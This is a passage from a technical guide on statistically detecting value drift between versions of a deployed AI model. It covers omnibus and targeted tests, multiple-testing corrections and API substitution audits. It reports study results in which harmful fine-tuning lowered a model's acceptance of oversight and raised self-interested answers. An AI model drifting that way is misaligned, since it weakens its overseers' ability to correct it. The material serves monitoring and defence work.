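Cai and colleagues were much less optimistic about MMD. They tested for 8-bit quantisation with the same kernel as Gao and colleagues, using 50-token continuations of 25 Wikipedia prompts. On the smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate. The test did better on larger models, but its power on those also fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised model.

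The 77.4% median in Gao and colleagues' study includes 4-bit models and watermarks, which explains part of the gap. This difference in coverage can't explain all of it, because they also report good power against 8-bit models. They estimated the null distribution from fresh reference answers, whereas Cai and colleagues shuffled the existing ones, which can reduce power somewhat. The rank-test study found the same weakness on 8-bit Gemma and Mistral, so a tester should check whether the higher figure applies to a new model.

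Cai and colleagues also argue that legitimate differences in serving software can trigger rejections. They point to large distances at Together.ai, a reputable provider, but give no rejection rate, and Together.ai passed every test in the original audit. (Liang co-founded the company, as the audit discloses.) Zhu and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which one service left out the space at the start of each answer and so shifted every later character by one place. MMD with a Hamming kernel rejected that service every time, but only 21% of the time after they restored the space. The rank test rejected it 19% of the time without that correction.

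The small numerical differences that make one model's text diverge between machines can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on checking a model's outputs against a trusted copy, notes that the number of other requests the server is handling also matters. It cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

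A tester can allow for this by widening the null hypothesis to include every acceptable way of running the model. Karvonen and colleagues collect scores from several honest setups and raise an alarm only when a score falls outside the combined range. This makes small changes harder to detect, such as an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 after they pooled two types of graphics card for one Qwen model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad null hypothesis and reports more encouraging results. Its audit met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services and detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

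The developer of the weekly assistant can do the same by collecting sets of answers from the reference version on different servers and software releases. If an update's answers differ from the reference answers by no more than those sets differ from one another, the difference gives no reason to suspect the model itself.

### What a rejection means for values

Like other tests of a point null, omnibus tests are more useful to an outsider who suspects a model has been swapped than to a developer who has just updated one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation, such as a check of the twelve value dimensions. The alarm can't replace that check, because prompting a model with the letter "x" doesn't test its honesty or its attitude to oversight.

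A large change in text can also have nothing to do with values. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An omnibus test might well have correctly detected this change, but it was not value drift.

To narrow down the cause, the developer can repeat the test on the saved answers after removing one kind of difference at a time, for instance by stripping the formatting, cutting all answers to the same length or keeping only the judge's categories. If the versions no longer differ significantly, the change may have been in what was removed, but the test may also have lost power. The developer can also test named features separately. The preprint *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions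 of features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests corrected for multiple testing. A rejection then at least identifies the feature that changed.

When an omnibus test finds nothing, the developer needs to know how much value drift it could have missed. Kaplan complains that no earlier study of behavioural drift in deployed models reports the smallest change it could detect. The auditing studies do report power, but mostly against quantisation, fine-tuning and substituted models, and their figures can't be converted into percentage points of honesty. The developer could measure the omnibus test's sensitivity by running it on models with a known amount of drift, such as Kaplan's mixtures of good and harmful medical advice, and recording the smallest drift it reliably detects.

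## Choosing between one broad test and several targeted tests

A developer with scores on twelve value dimensions can test one dimension chosen in advance, test all twelve separately, or combine them in a single test. The best choice depends on how many dimensions moved and in which directions, which the developer doesn't know beforehand.

### Three drifts and four tests

The table gives each method's power against three drifts, assuming the twelve drift estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 3 points, as in the oversight example. All four methods have a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

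| Method | One dimension falls by 9 points | All twelve fall by 3 points | Six fall and six rise by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted test of one drifting dimension | 85% | 17% | 17% |
| Twelve tests with a Bonferroni correction | 55% | 32% | 32% |
| Chi-square test of all twelve | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Test of the overall average | 14% | 93% | 5% |

A fall of 9 points is 3 standard errors, which is 1.04 past the targeted test's threshold of 1.96, so the power is 85%.

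With twelve dimensions, the Bonferroni correction runs each test at a significance level of 5%/12, or about 0.42%, which raises the threshold to 2.87 standard errors. A drift of 3 standard errors in one dimension is barely above this threshold, so the power to detect it falls to 55%. The chance of any alarm is 57%, including false alarms on the other eleven dimensions. If all twelve dimensions instead fall by one standard error, each has a 3.1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.969¹², or 32%.

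For the chi-square test, the developer divides each measured drift by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With no true drift, the total averages 12 and exceeds the threshold of 21.0 in 5% of weeks. A single true drift of 3 standard errors adds 3² = 9 to the average, raising it to 21, right at the threshold. The power is 45% rather than 50% because the distribution is skewed, with slightly more than half of it below its average. Twelve drifts of one standard error raise the average by 12 to 24, and the power is 60%. Squaring removes the signs, so the direction of each drift makes no difference.

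The average of twelve independent estimates, each with a standard error of 3 points, has a standard error of 3/√12, or 0.87 points. A 9-point fall in one dimension lowers the average by only 0.75 points, which a test of the average detects 14% of the time. If all twelve dimensions fall by 3 points, the average also falls by 3 points, or 3.5 standard errors, and the test detects the change 93% of the time. If half the dimensions rise and half fall by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

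A single targeted test has an 85% chance of detecting a 9-point drift only if the developer picks the right dimension. If the developer tests oversight when honesty has drifted, the test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and that alarm would be false. Twelve corrected tests have a 55% chance of detecting the same drift, so a single targeted test is more likely to detect it only if the developer picks the right dimension more than about two times in three (0.55/0.85).

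The chi-square test can overtake the corrected tests when drift is spread over just two dimensions. If two dimensions drift by 6.4 points each instead of one by 9, the sum of squares stays the same, so the chi-square test still has a 45% chance of raising an alarm. But the chance that at least one of the twelve corrected tests raises an alarm falls from 57% to 43%.

These figures depend on the estimates being independent. That is plausible when each dimension has its own items, but less so when a judge scores the same answers on all twelve dimensions. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average's power to detect a general 3-point fall would drop from 93% to 39%. The chi-square test's false-alarm rate would rise to about 9%, so the developer would need a version of the test that uses the estimated correlations.

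### How more dimensions change the comparison

The choice between the chi-square test and the corrected tests depends on which drifts the test must detect. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) explain in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the chi-square test has the best worst-case power when the squared drifts add up to at least a given amount. If instead at least one dimension has drifted by a given amount, looking only at the largest drift gives the best worst-case power as the number of dimensions grows. The Bonferroni correction does this when the standard errors are equal.

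The difference becomes large when only one of many dimensions drifts. With 12 dimensions, detecting that drift 80% of the time requires a shift of about 3.7 standard errors with the corrected tests and 4.2 with the chi-square test. With 1,000 dimensions, the required shifts rise to 4.9 and 10.8. The corrected tests' threshold rises slowly as dimensions are added, while the chi-square test's sum includes the noise from the 999 dimensions that didn't drift.

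Arias-Castro and colleagues also show that, for p dimensions, the chi-square test is essentially optimal when at least about √p of them drift, and the largest-drift test is essentially optimal when at most about p^(1/4) do. For p = 12, these thresholds are 3.5 and 1.9, which roughly agrees with the crossover at two dimensions above. But the theorems concern very large p, so the direct calculation is more reliable for twelve dimensions.

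Between those limits, they recommend higher criticism, a method that checks whether too many dimensions have moderately large drifts. For example, an unchanged model should have an average of 0.6 of its twelve dimensions beyond 1.96 standard errors, so three would be suspicious even if none passed the Bonferroni threshold. The method compares the observed and expected numbers at every threshold and takes the largest standardised excess. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) finds a similar division for counts, which would suit a developer who records the number of violations in each dimension. A Bonferroni test can detect a few sufficiently large changes. The paper conjectures that Fisher's method of combining p-values does best when changes are widespread, but proves this only for a one-sided version.

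### The limits of omnibus power

An omnibus test of the text itself has to cover far more than twelve kinds of change. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that no omnibus test can have high power against all of them. He calls each pattern of change a direction. Two directions are orthogonal if a shift along one has no component along the other, as with honesty and oversight in the table.

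Suppose a test has significance level α. For each orthogonal direction, take the test's highest power against shifts of up to K standard errors, subtract α and square the result. However large the sample, the sum over all directions is at most

α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

At the 5% level with K = 2, the limit is about 2.55. Each direction in which the power reaches 50% uses up at least (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, of that limit, so there can be at most twelve such directions. Twelve is only an upper limit, and the chi-square test on twelve dimensions has about 20% power against a 2-standard-error drift in one of them.

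The theorem applies to small changes, with normally distributed noise or a close equivalent, and a fixed significance level. It has little bearing on large changes. At K = 3, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,900 directions, far more than twelve value dimensions. More data also makes any particular drift easier to detect, because the drift becomes larger relative to the standard error. But long text answers can vary in many thousands of directions, and a test of them will miss drift in most of those directions when the drift is near the limit of detection.

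Every omnibus test is therefore better at detecting some changes than others. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, is most sensitive to shifts in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to learn these differences and choose a test that is good at detecting the changes they care about.

Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, are more optimistic. They concluded that tests that use the data to choose how many patterns of change to look for are true omnibus tests that adapt well. Janssen replies that the two results use different definitions of efficiency. Inglot and Ledwina's definition lets the significance level shrink towards zero and considers changes that become large compared with the noise. A weekly check is closer to Janssen's setting, because it has a fixed level of perhaps 5% and looks for drifts of two or three standard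 errors. In a later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen (2003) also concludes that no adaptive test is best overall.

### Kernel tests and the number of dimensions

Two papers from one group seem to disagree about maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel test that compares the similarity of answers within and between versions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) found that MMD loses power as the number of dimensions grows. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) found that MMD can be as powerful as a test designed only for differences in means.

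The first result depends on whether the drift grows as dimensions are added. Earlier simulations by other researchers shifted every coordinate by one unit, so each new dimension added evidence and power fell only slowly. Reddi and colleagues shifted only the first coordinate, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, stayed constant. Power then fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried. Their evidence comes from simulations and calculations for a few simple families of distributions, and they say it doesn't settle the question in general.

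The second paper assumes that the two distributions differ only in their means, have the same covariance, and have no small set of directions that dominates the variation. The difference must be small relative to the noise, and the sample can't be too large relative to the number of dimensions. The kernel must also be wider than the typical distance between two data points. The proof doesn't cover the usual choice of width, the median distance, but that choice worked in simulations. Under the paper's conditions, the kernel test detects a difference in means as well as the mean test does, and it can also detect other kinds of change.

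Both results can hold because the mean test also loses power as the number of dimensions grows. It adds up squared differences over every dimension, so it is more like the chi-square test in the table than the targeted test, which has 85% power. When the noise is equal and independent in every dimension and the drift is weak, the formula from Ramdas and colleagues implies that 100 times as many dimensions require 10 times as many answers. Knowing which dimension to test helps much more than knowing that the change is in the means, so the second paper is not a reason to replace a test of oversight with an omnibus test of the text.

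Cui, Li and Song (2025), in the preprint *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, attribute some of the loss of power to directions that are hard to estimate from a small sample. Their test keeps only the leading directions, which can be estimated well, and it had higher power than existing kernel tests in their simulations. This could be risky for detecting value drift, because the leading directions in a set of text answers may well reflect topic, length or style, and the test could discard the directions that show a change in a model's willingness to be stopped.

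### An average that hid an 18-point fall

The preliminary run in Kaplan's drift study shows how an average can hide larger changes in individual dimensions. It used 47 items across seven dimensions to compare Qwen after harmful medical training with its matched control. The average score fell by 2.6 points (interval for the change −8.2 to +2.4). Self-interest fell by about 18 points (interval for the drop roughly 7 to 30), and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, a borderline result.

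The interval for the average implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the run could reliably detect only a fall of at least 7.6 points in the average. If the seven dimensions counted equally, self-interest alone would have had to fall by 53 points to lower the average that much. The two observed falls by themselves would have lowered the average by nearly 5 points. It fell by only 2.6, so the other five dimensions must have risen by a mean of about 3 points, perhaps by chance.

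This is good evidence against relying on an overall average, but not against broad tests as such. Self-interest and oversight moved by about 3 and 2 standard errors, which contribute 9 and 4 to a chi-square total. The threshold for seven dimensions is 14.1, and the remaining five would add about 5 by chance alone, so a chi-square test would probably have raised an alarm. (With about seven items per dimension, these figures are rough.)

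### What each approach leaves out

The best argument for a broad test is that developers can't list every way a model might change. But a chi-square test of twelve value scores doesn't solve this problem, because it only combines dimensions that developers have already named. Detecting an unnamed change requires an omnibus test of the model's responses, on prompts where the change affects them. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use, though the study didn't include this.

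An alarm from a broad test may have nothing to do with values, whereas a targeted test can show, for example, that acceptance of oversight fell by 9 points. The developer can then read the relevant answers and decide whether to hold back the update.

That advantage depends on each item measuring the value it is labeled with. Kaplan reviewed each item against several rules, and breaking them could create false drift. One rule is that the setting must establish who has authority. Suppose the user in an item only claims to be the operator and orders the assistant to shut down. An update that makes the assistant more careful about such claims would then look like a loss of oversight acceptance. Another rule is that a chat item can't ask for something impossible in a chat, such as sending an email, because a refusal might only reflect that limitation. Adding more items with the same flaw would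 make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### A broad screen followed by fresh data

A developer can use a broad test to decide when to look more closely, then run targeted tests on new answers. Kaplan did something similar by choosing self-interest and oversight from the preliminary run and writing new items for both. On the new items, the fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12. The fall in oversight shrank from 16 points to about 3 and was no longer robust.

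When a dimension is chosen because it moved a lot, some shrinkage in its estimated change is normal on retesting. In the example where all twelve dimensions fall by 3 points, a dimension must show a change of at least 8.6 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, nearly three times the true change. The fresh data correct this overestimate, provided the developer reports the second estimate without averaging it with the first. The fresh data should also come from new items, because the old ones may have been an unlucky selection.

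Suppose the developer screens with the chi-square test and follows up with twelve corrected tests, running each stage at the 5% level. Both stages flag an unchanged model only 0.25% of the time, but they identify a 9-point fall in one dimension only 0.45 × 0.55, or 25%, of the time. Running the screen at 20% and the follow-up at 25% raises the overall false-alarm rate to 5% and the power to 0.73 × 0.75, or 55%, the same as for twelve corrected tests without a screen.

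The screen increases power only if the developer uses it to concentrate the follow-up on a few dimensions. Dividing 360 new items among the three most suspicious dimensions gives each one 120 items and halves its standard error to 1.5 points. The follow-up would then almost certainly confirm a 9-point fall in any of the three, and the overall power would be only a little below the screen's 73%. However, someone has to write 360 new items for each follow-up, and the screen would trigger a follow-up in one week out of five even if the model had not changed.

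This calculation doesn't hold for a text-based screen, which may raise an alarm after every update even when no value has changed. The false-alarm rate for value drift is then the follow-up's own rate, 25% instead of 5%. To keep the overall rate at 5% with such a screen, the follow-up needs a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The follow-up can also miss a real drift, so a null result is not an all-clear. If all twelve dimensions fall by 3 points, the chi-square screen at 5% detects the change 60% of the time, but twelve corrected tests on fresh data then find no significant change in any dimension about two times in three. Adding a test of the average across dimensions to the follow-up would help. In Kaplan's study, the follow-up on oversight missed a change because Qwen's reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same harmful training lowered acceptance of oversight by 17 points.

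### Splitting the error budget

The developer can instead run several kinds of test on the same answers and divide the 5% among them. The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

One option is to split a 5% false-alarm rate evenly between the overall average and the twelve corrected tests. This covers both a general fall and a fall in a single dimension, with a small loss of power for each. The chance of identifying a single dimension that falls by 9 points drops from 55% to 47%, and the chance of detecting a general 3-point fall drops from 93% to 89%. But if six dimensions fall and six rise by 3 points, this combination raises an alarm only about 22% of the time, compared with 60% for the chi-square test.

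Another option is to reserve part of the budget for the most important dimension. If oversight gets 2% and the other eleven dimensions share 3%, the power to detect a 9-point fall rises from 55% to 75% for oversight and drops to 50% for each of the others.

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) builds an omnibus test by calculating MMD with several kernels, some sensitive to broad differences and others to fine ones, and combining the results into one statistic that accounts for their correlations. In their simulations, this test detected a wider range of changes than a single kernel did. They note that setting aside part of the data to choose the best kernel instead can reduce power when samples are small. The combined test still can't detect a difference that none of its kernels picks up with the available data.

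The developer has to fix any split before seeing the results. In the plan that favours oversight, the threshold is 2.33 standard errors for oversight and 3.0 for everything else. Suppose honesty then falls by 7.5 points, or 2.5 standard errors. This doesn't trigger an alarm under the plan, but it would if the developer decided after seeing the result that honesty had been the priority all along and applied the 2.33 threshold to it. The developer could do the same for any of the twelve dimensions.

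## Correcting for many value dimensions

Without a correction, the twelve weekly tests have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm on an unchanged model. The right correction depends on what the developer does after an alarm.

If any alarm holds back the week's update, one false alarm does as much damage as three, so the developer should control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among the tests. If an alarm only means that someone reads the answers, a few false alarms among many real ones are tolerable, and the developer can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The two rates are equal when nothing has drifted, because every alarm is then false, but they differ once some dimensions drift.

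### Three corrections applied to twelve p-values

Suppose the week's twelve tests give p-values of 0.0003, 0.0021, 0.0060, 0.0140, 0.0190, 0.034, 0.11, 0.21, 0.38, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.90. Six are below 0.05, so without a correction the developer would declare six drifts.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 5%/12, or 0.0042, and only two fall below that threshold. However the tests are related, the chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 12 × 5%/12 = 5%.

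Sture Holm's 1979 method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, the next with 5%/10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The divisor can shrink because if the first declared drift is real, at most eleven tests could raise a false alarm, and if it isn't, the false alarm has already happened. Here the third p-value, 0.0060, is above 0.0050, so Holm's method declares two drifts, as Bonferroni does. If it had been 0.0045, Holm would have declared three and Bonferroni two. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never declares fewer drifts, but Bonferroni is easier to plan a study around.

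Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below k × 5%/12, then declares drift in the dimensions with the k smallest p-values. With a cut-off of 0.019, twelve unchanged dimensions would produce 12 × 0.019 = 0.23 false alarms on average. Five p-values are at or below that cut-off, so false alarms should make up no more than about 0.23/5 = 4.6% of the declared drifts. A cut-off of 0.034 would include a sixth p-value but raise that bound to 0.41/6 = 6.8%, above the 5% limit, so the method declares five drifts.

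| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |

The 5% is an average over many weeks, so it doesn't mean that each of the five drifts has a 95% chance of being real. The drift with a p-value of 0.0190 is much more doubtful than the one with 0.0003.

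### When the dimensions are related

Correlated errors between dimensions affect the false-alarm rate. For example, when a judge scores the same answers on all twelve dimensions, an unlucky set of answers can lower several scores at once. An update that really lowers both honesty and acceptance of oversight does not affect the false-alarm rate.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulates the effect of related errors. In each of 2,000 runs, four models answered 400 shared questions, and the simulation compared all six pairs. The models were equally accurate, so any difference found was false. The comparisons overlap, since A against B and A against C both use A's answers. Uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19% of runs, compared with 26% if the six tests had been independent. The Bonferroni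 correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

In real data from six small models tested on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before the correction, and 3 still did after it.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when errors are positively related. The Westfall-Young method measures the relationship from the data. If each item has scores on all twelve dimensions, it works as follows:

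1. For each dimension, divide the average change by its standard error.
2. Choose a random set of items and swap the two versions' labels on them, making the same swaps in all twelve dimensions.
3. Recompute the twelve ratios and record the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed is the threshold for every dimension.

Because each swap applies to all twelve scores at once, the shuffled data keep the relationships between dimensions. If the errors in every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 2.77 standard errors instead of Bonferroni's 2.87, and the developer would still declare only two of the twelve drifts. At a correlation of 0.9, the threshold would be about 2.41, and the developer would declare four. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple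 testing under dependence* (2011) proves that the method has the best possible power for a broad class of problems as the number of tests goes to infinity, but this result is little guide to its power with twelve tests. If each dimension has its own items, as in the weekly check, the errors are close to independent and the method has almost no advantage over Bonferroni.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method holds under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1. The second threshold is then 0.0027 and the third 0.0040, so only two of the five drifts remain significant.

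### Deciding what belongs to the family

The family is the set of tests that the correction covers, and its size can change which drifts are significant. Suppose the developer adds twelve dimensions of writing style that have not changed and all have large p-values. The Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.00208, so the drift with a p-value of 0.0021 is no longer significant. Benjamini-Hochberg flags three drifts in values instead of five.

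If all twelve style dimensions have clearly changed, the opposite happens. Their p-values take the first twelve ranks, so the smallest value p-value ranks 13th out of 24. The sixth-smallest value p-value, 0.034, ranks 18th and passes its threshold of 18 × 5%/24 = 0.0375. The developer therefore declares six drifts in values, as many as with no correction. The false discovery rate over all 24 dimensions is still controlled, but the correctly detected style changes can keep it low even when many of the alarms about values are false. A developer who cares about values should therefore correct for them as a separate family.

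A reasonable rule is to group every test that could trigger the same decision into one family. If a result on any of twelve value dimensions can block an update, all twelve tests belong in the same family. If the developer also tests each dimension with reasoning on and off, as Kaplan recommends for models that can reason before answering, the family has 24 tests. A second judge or a second statistic adds more tests if the developer would act on its result.

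The family of tests to correct for includes comparisons that nobody reports. Chandrahas re-examined a published table of nine models' MMLU scores and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs, though the ranking draws attention only to the eight pairs of neighbours. Three of those eight gaps were not significant after correction. The published accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for all three, so separate tests would have found all eight gaps significant. Correcting for 36 pairs instead of eight did not change the adjusted results for these three gaps, because the other 28 gaps are so large that Holm's method declares them significant before it reaches the doubtful ones.

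The family of tests has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) studied whether 37 language models can stand in for people answering workplace questionnaires with 12 subscales. Before querying any model, they fixed the comparisons and the correction, and they published the locked plan with their code. They also disclose two later additions. A developer can do the same by saving a dated file that lists the dimensions, items, tests and thresholds, and dating each revision.

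### Testing groups before members

Twelve dimensions may fall into natural groups. Suppose the developer makes three groups of four, covering control, honesty and the treatment of users, and gives each group a third of the 5%, or 1.67%. The developer first runs a chi-square test on each whole group, then tests individual dimensions only in groups with a significant result. A significant result means that at least one of the four dimensions has drifted, so at most three can still produce a false alarm. Each dimension in the group therefore gets a threshold of 1.67%/3, or 0.56%.

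Whether this helps depends on how the p-values fall among the groups:

| Group | p-values of its members | Group p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.0060, 0.0140, 0.0190, 0.034 | 0.0001 | Group declared, no single dimension |
| Honesty | 0.0003, 0.11, 0.52, 0.90 | 0.003 | One dimension declared |
| Treatment of users | 0.0021, 0.21, 0.38, 0.71 | 0.018 | Nothing declared |

In the control group, no dimension passes the Bonferroni threshold on its own, but four moderate changes together are strong evidence that something has drifted. The developer can hold back the update without knowing which dimension is responsible. Grouping can also miss a change. The third group's test narrowly fails, so the developer never tests the dimension with a p-value of 0.0021, even though it would have passed an ordinary Bonferroni correction. Grouping works best when the dimensions in a group tend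 to drift together.

Even when a group is tested as a whole, the tests of its members still need correction. Mandujano Reyes recommends an overall test of all models, followed by corrected comparisons of pairs. If one of four models is much worse than three equal ones, the overall test will almost always be significant. Uncorrected comparisons would then find a false difference among the three equal models about 12% of the time.

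Drug trials often use another kind of hierarchy, in which researchers test the most important outcome first and go on to the next only if they find an effect. This design is bad for detecting drift because a developer who tested acceptance of oversight first and found no change would never test honesty.

### What the correction costs

With the Bonferroni threshold of 2.87 standard errors in place of 1.96, the sample-size formula calls for

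(2.87 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.75

times as many items, or 75% more. With the same items, the minimum detectable drift rises by about a third. For oversight it goes from 8.4 points to 11.1.

The table extends the calculation to stricter standards. The last column applies it to the earlier honesty example, in which detecting a 5-point drift took 189 items with four samples each.

| Standard for false alarms | Threshold (standard errors) | Items relative to one uncorrected test | Honesty items needed |
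|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for one test | 1.96 | 1.00 | 189 |
| 5% a week over 12 dimensions | 2.87 | 1.75 | 330 |
| 5% a week over 12 dimensions, reasoning on and off | 3.08 | 1.96 | 369 |
| 1% a week over 12 dimensions | 3.34 | 2.23 | 420 |
| 5% a year over 12 dimensions and 52 weeks | 3.94 | 2.92 | 550 |

After the first dozen tests, the number of items needed per test rises slowly as more tests are added. Going from 12 tests to 24 raises it by about 12%, and with 1,000 tests, each needs only about three times as many items as a single test would alone. Dropping a dimension that matters just to soften the correction is therefore seldom worthwhile, although each new dimension also needs its own items.

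Benjamini-Hochberg requires fewer extra items when many dimensions drift. If four others have clearly drifted, a fifth has a threshold of 2.1% and needs only about 27% more items than in an uncorrected test. If only one dimension drifts, it needs nearly the same number of items as with Bonferroni.

### Error budgets across successive updates

Correcting for the twelve tests within each week still leaves 52 chances of error a year. At a family-wise error rate of 5% a week, the developer can expect to hold back two or three good updates a year. Controlling the false discovery rate each week doesn't solve this. Suppose the model drifts in one dimension in two weeks of the year and is unchanged in the other fifty. About 2.5 of those fifty weeks will produce false alarms, so more than half of the year's alarms are false, even though the false discovery rate is at most 5% in every week.

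The last row of the table avoids this by dividing 5% over a whole year, but that requires a fixed end date, which online methods don't need. In the problem *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes, p-values arrive one at a time, and the analyst has to decide on each before the next arrives, using a threshold that may depend on earlier results. Dean Foster and Robert Stine's 2008 solution, alpha-investing, tracks how much error is still permitted. Each test reduces that amount, and each declared drift restores some of it.

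One version of LORD, a later method of this kind, is easy to calculate. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) gives the condition that the starting budget plus the reward for a discovery must not exceed the target rate. Suppose the budget and the reward are each 2.5%, and the developer tests oversight once a week. Each is divided among the tests that follow it, with 1/2 going to the first, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third, and 1/(k(k + 1)) to the k-th, so that the fractions add up to one. The first week's threshold is 1.25%, the second's is 0.42% and the tenth's is 0.02%. If the developer declares a drift at the tenth test, the reward raises the eleventh threshold to 1.27%.

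If there has been no discovery by week 52, the threshold is only 0.0009%, and the minimum detectable drift for oversight has grown from 8.4 to about 16 points. A slower spending plan would delay the decline but couldn't prevent it, because the fractions can't add up to more than one. This suits safety monitoring poorly, because a long period without discoveries is no reason to make the tests less sensitive.

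SAFFRON, a successor to LORD, preserves some of the budget by deducting nothing for tests whose p-values fall below a chosen cut-off. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), it can make more discoveries than an improved version of LORD if a substantial fraction of the tests have real and strong effects. Most weekly tests of a well-behaved assistant should find no change, so they don't meet this condition.

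Rewards cause a further problem when the developer compares every version with the same fixed reference. If acceptance of oversight falls in March and stays low, the developer will declare the same drift every week and collect a reward each time. If all dimensions share one budget, those rewards loosen the tests of the other dimensions. The developer should count a drift once, when it first appears, and then stop testing that dimension until someone repairs the model or approves a new reference.

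The guarantees also require that the p-values not depend too strongly on one another. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) notes that earlier proofs for the ordinary false discovery rate assumed independence, and extends them to positive dependence between nearby tests. Reusing one stored set of reference answers creates dependence that lasts all year, because a set that is unrepresentative by chance affects every comparison. Collecting new reference answers each week removes this source of dependence.

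Approving an update can also be an error. Regulators of medical software use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that occurs when one slightly worse version after another passes its test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) finds in simulations that simple approval policies often allow bio-creep, and proposes limits on the expected number of bad approvals. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that online tests control their error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. A fixed list of items comes closer to meeting that condition than questions drawn from users' latest conversations.

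The assistant's developer faces a similar risk after a blocked release. Suppose twelve corrected tests have a 55% chance of catching a 9-point fall, so a version with that fault passes 45% of the time. If the developer makes an ineffective repair and tests again with fresh items and answers, the chance that at least one of the two attempts passes is about 70%. The developer should therefore have to show that a repaired version's drift is within tolerance, which is harder than producing no alarm.

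### Behaviours proposed by a search

So far the developer has named every dimension in advance. A language model can also search for changes nobody thought of, and may propose hundreds. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many such proposals are false.

Large models from several companies questioned a target model and proposed patterns in its behaviour. The two text tasks were to find when a target writes longer recipes in French than in English, and when it answers without hedging. Three image tasks concerned the colours of cats, left- and right-handed people, and mirror symmetry. Five search methods relied on the searching model's judgment to report patterns, with no statistical test. One asked the target about itself, while the most elaborate, an investigator agent, kept a research log and used what it had learned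 to choose its next questions.

The team tested each claim with 100 new queries to the target. False claims should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false claims. The estimate is rough, and can be too high when a pattern runs opposite to the claimed direction.

For the corrected version, each method spent half of its queries on the search and the other half on testing its proposals with new data. A relative of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses e-values, a measure of evidence suited to repeated inspection, then selected the claims to keep, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The table gives the estimated rates:

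| Search method | Text, untested | Text, corrected | Images, untested | Images, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Fixed set of probes | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Fixed probes, repeated | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

The correction met the target by a wide margin on text and roughly met it on images, apart from the self-reports. Madras and colleagues suggest that the excess on some tasks came from claims too vague to verify properly. The methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Some of that loss probably comes from using half of the queries for testing, which left fewer for the search.

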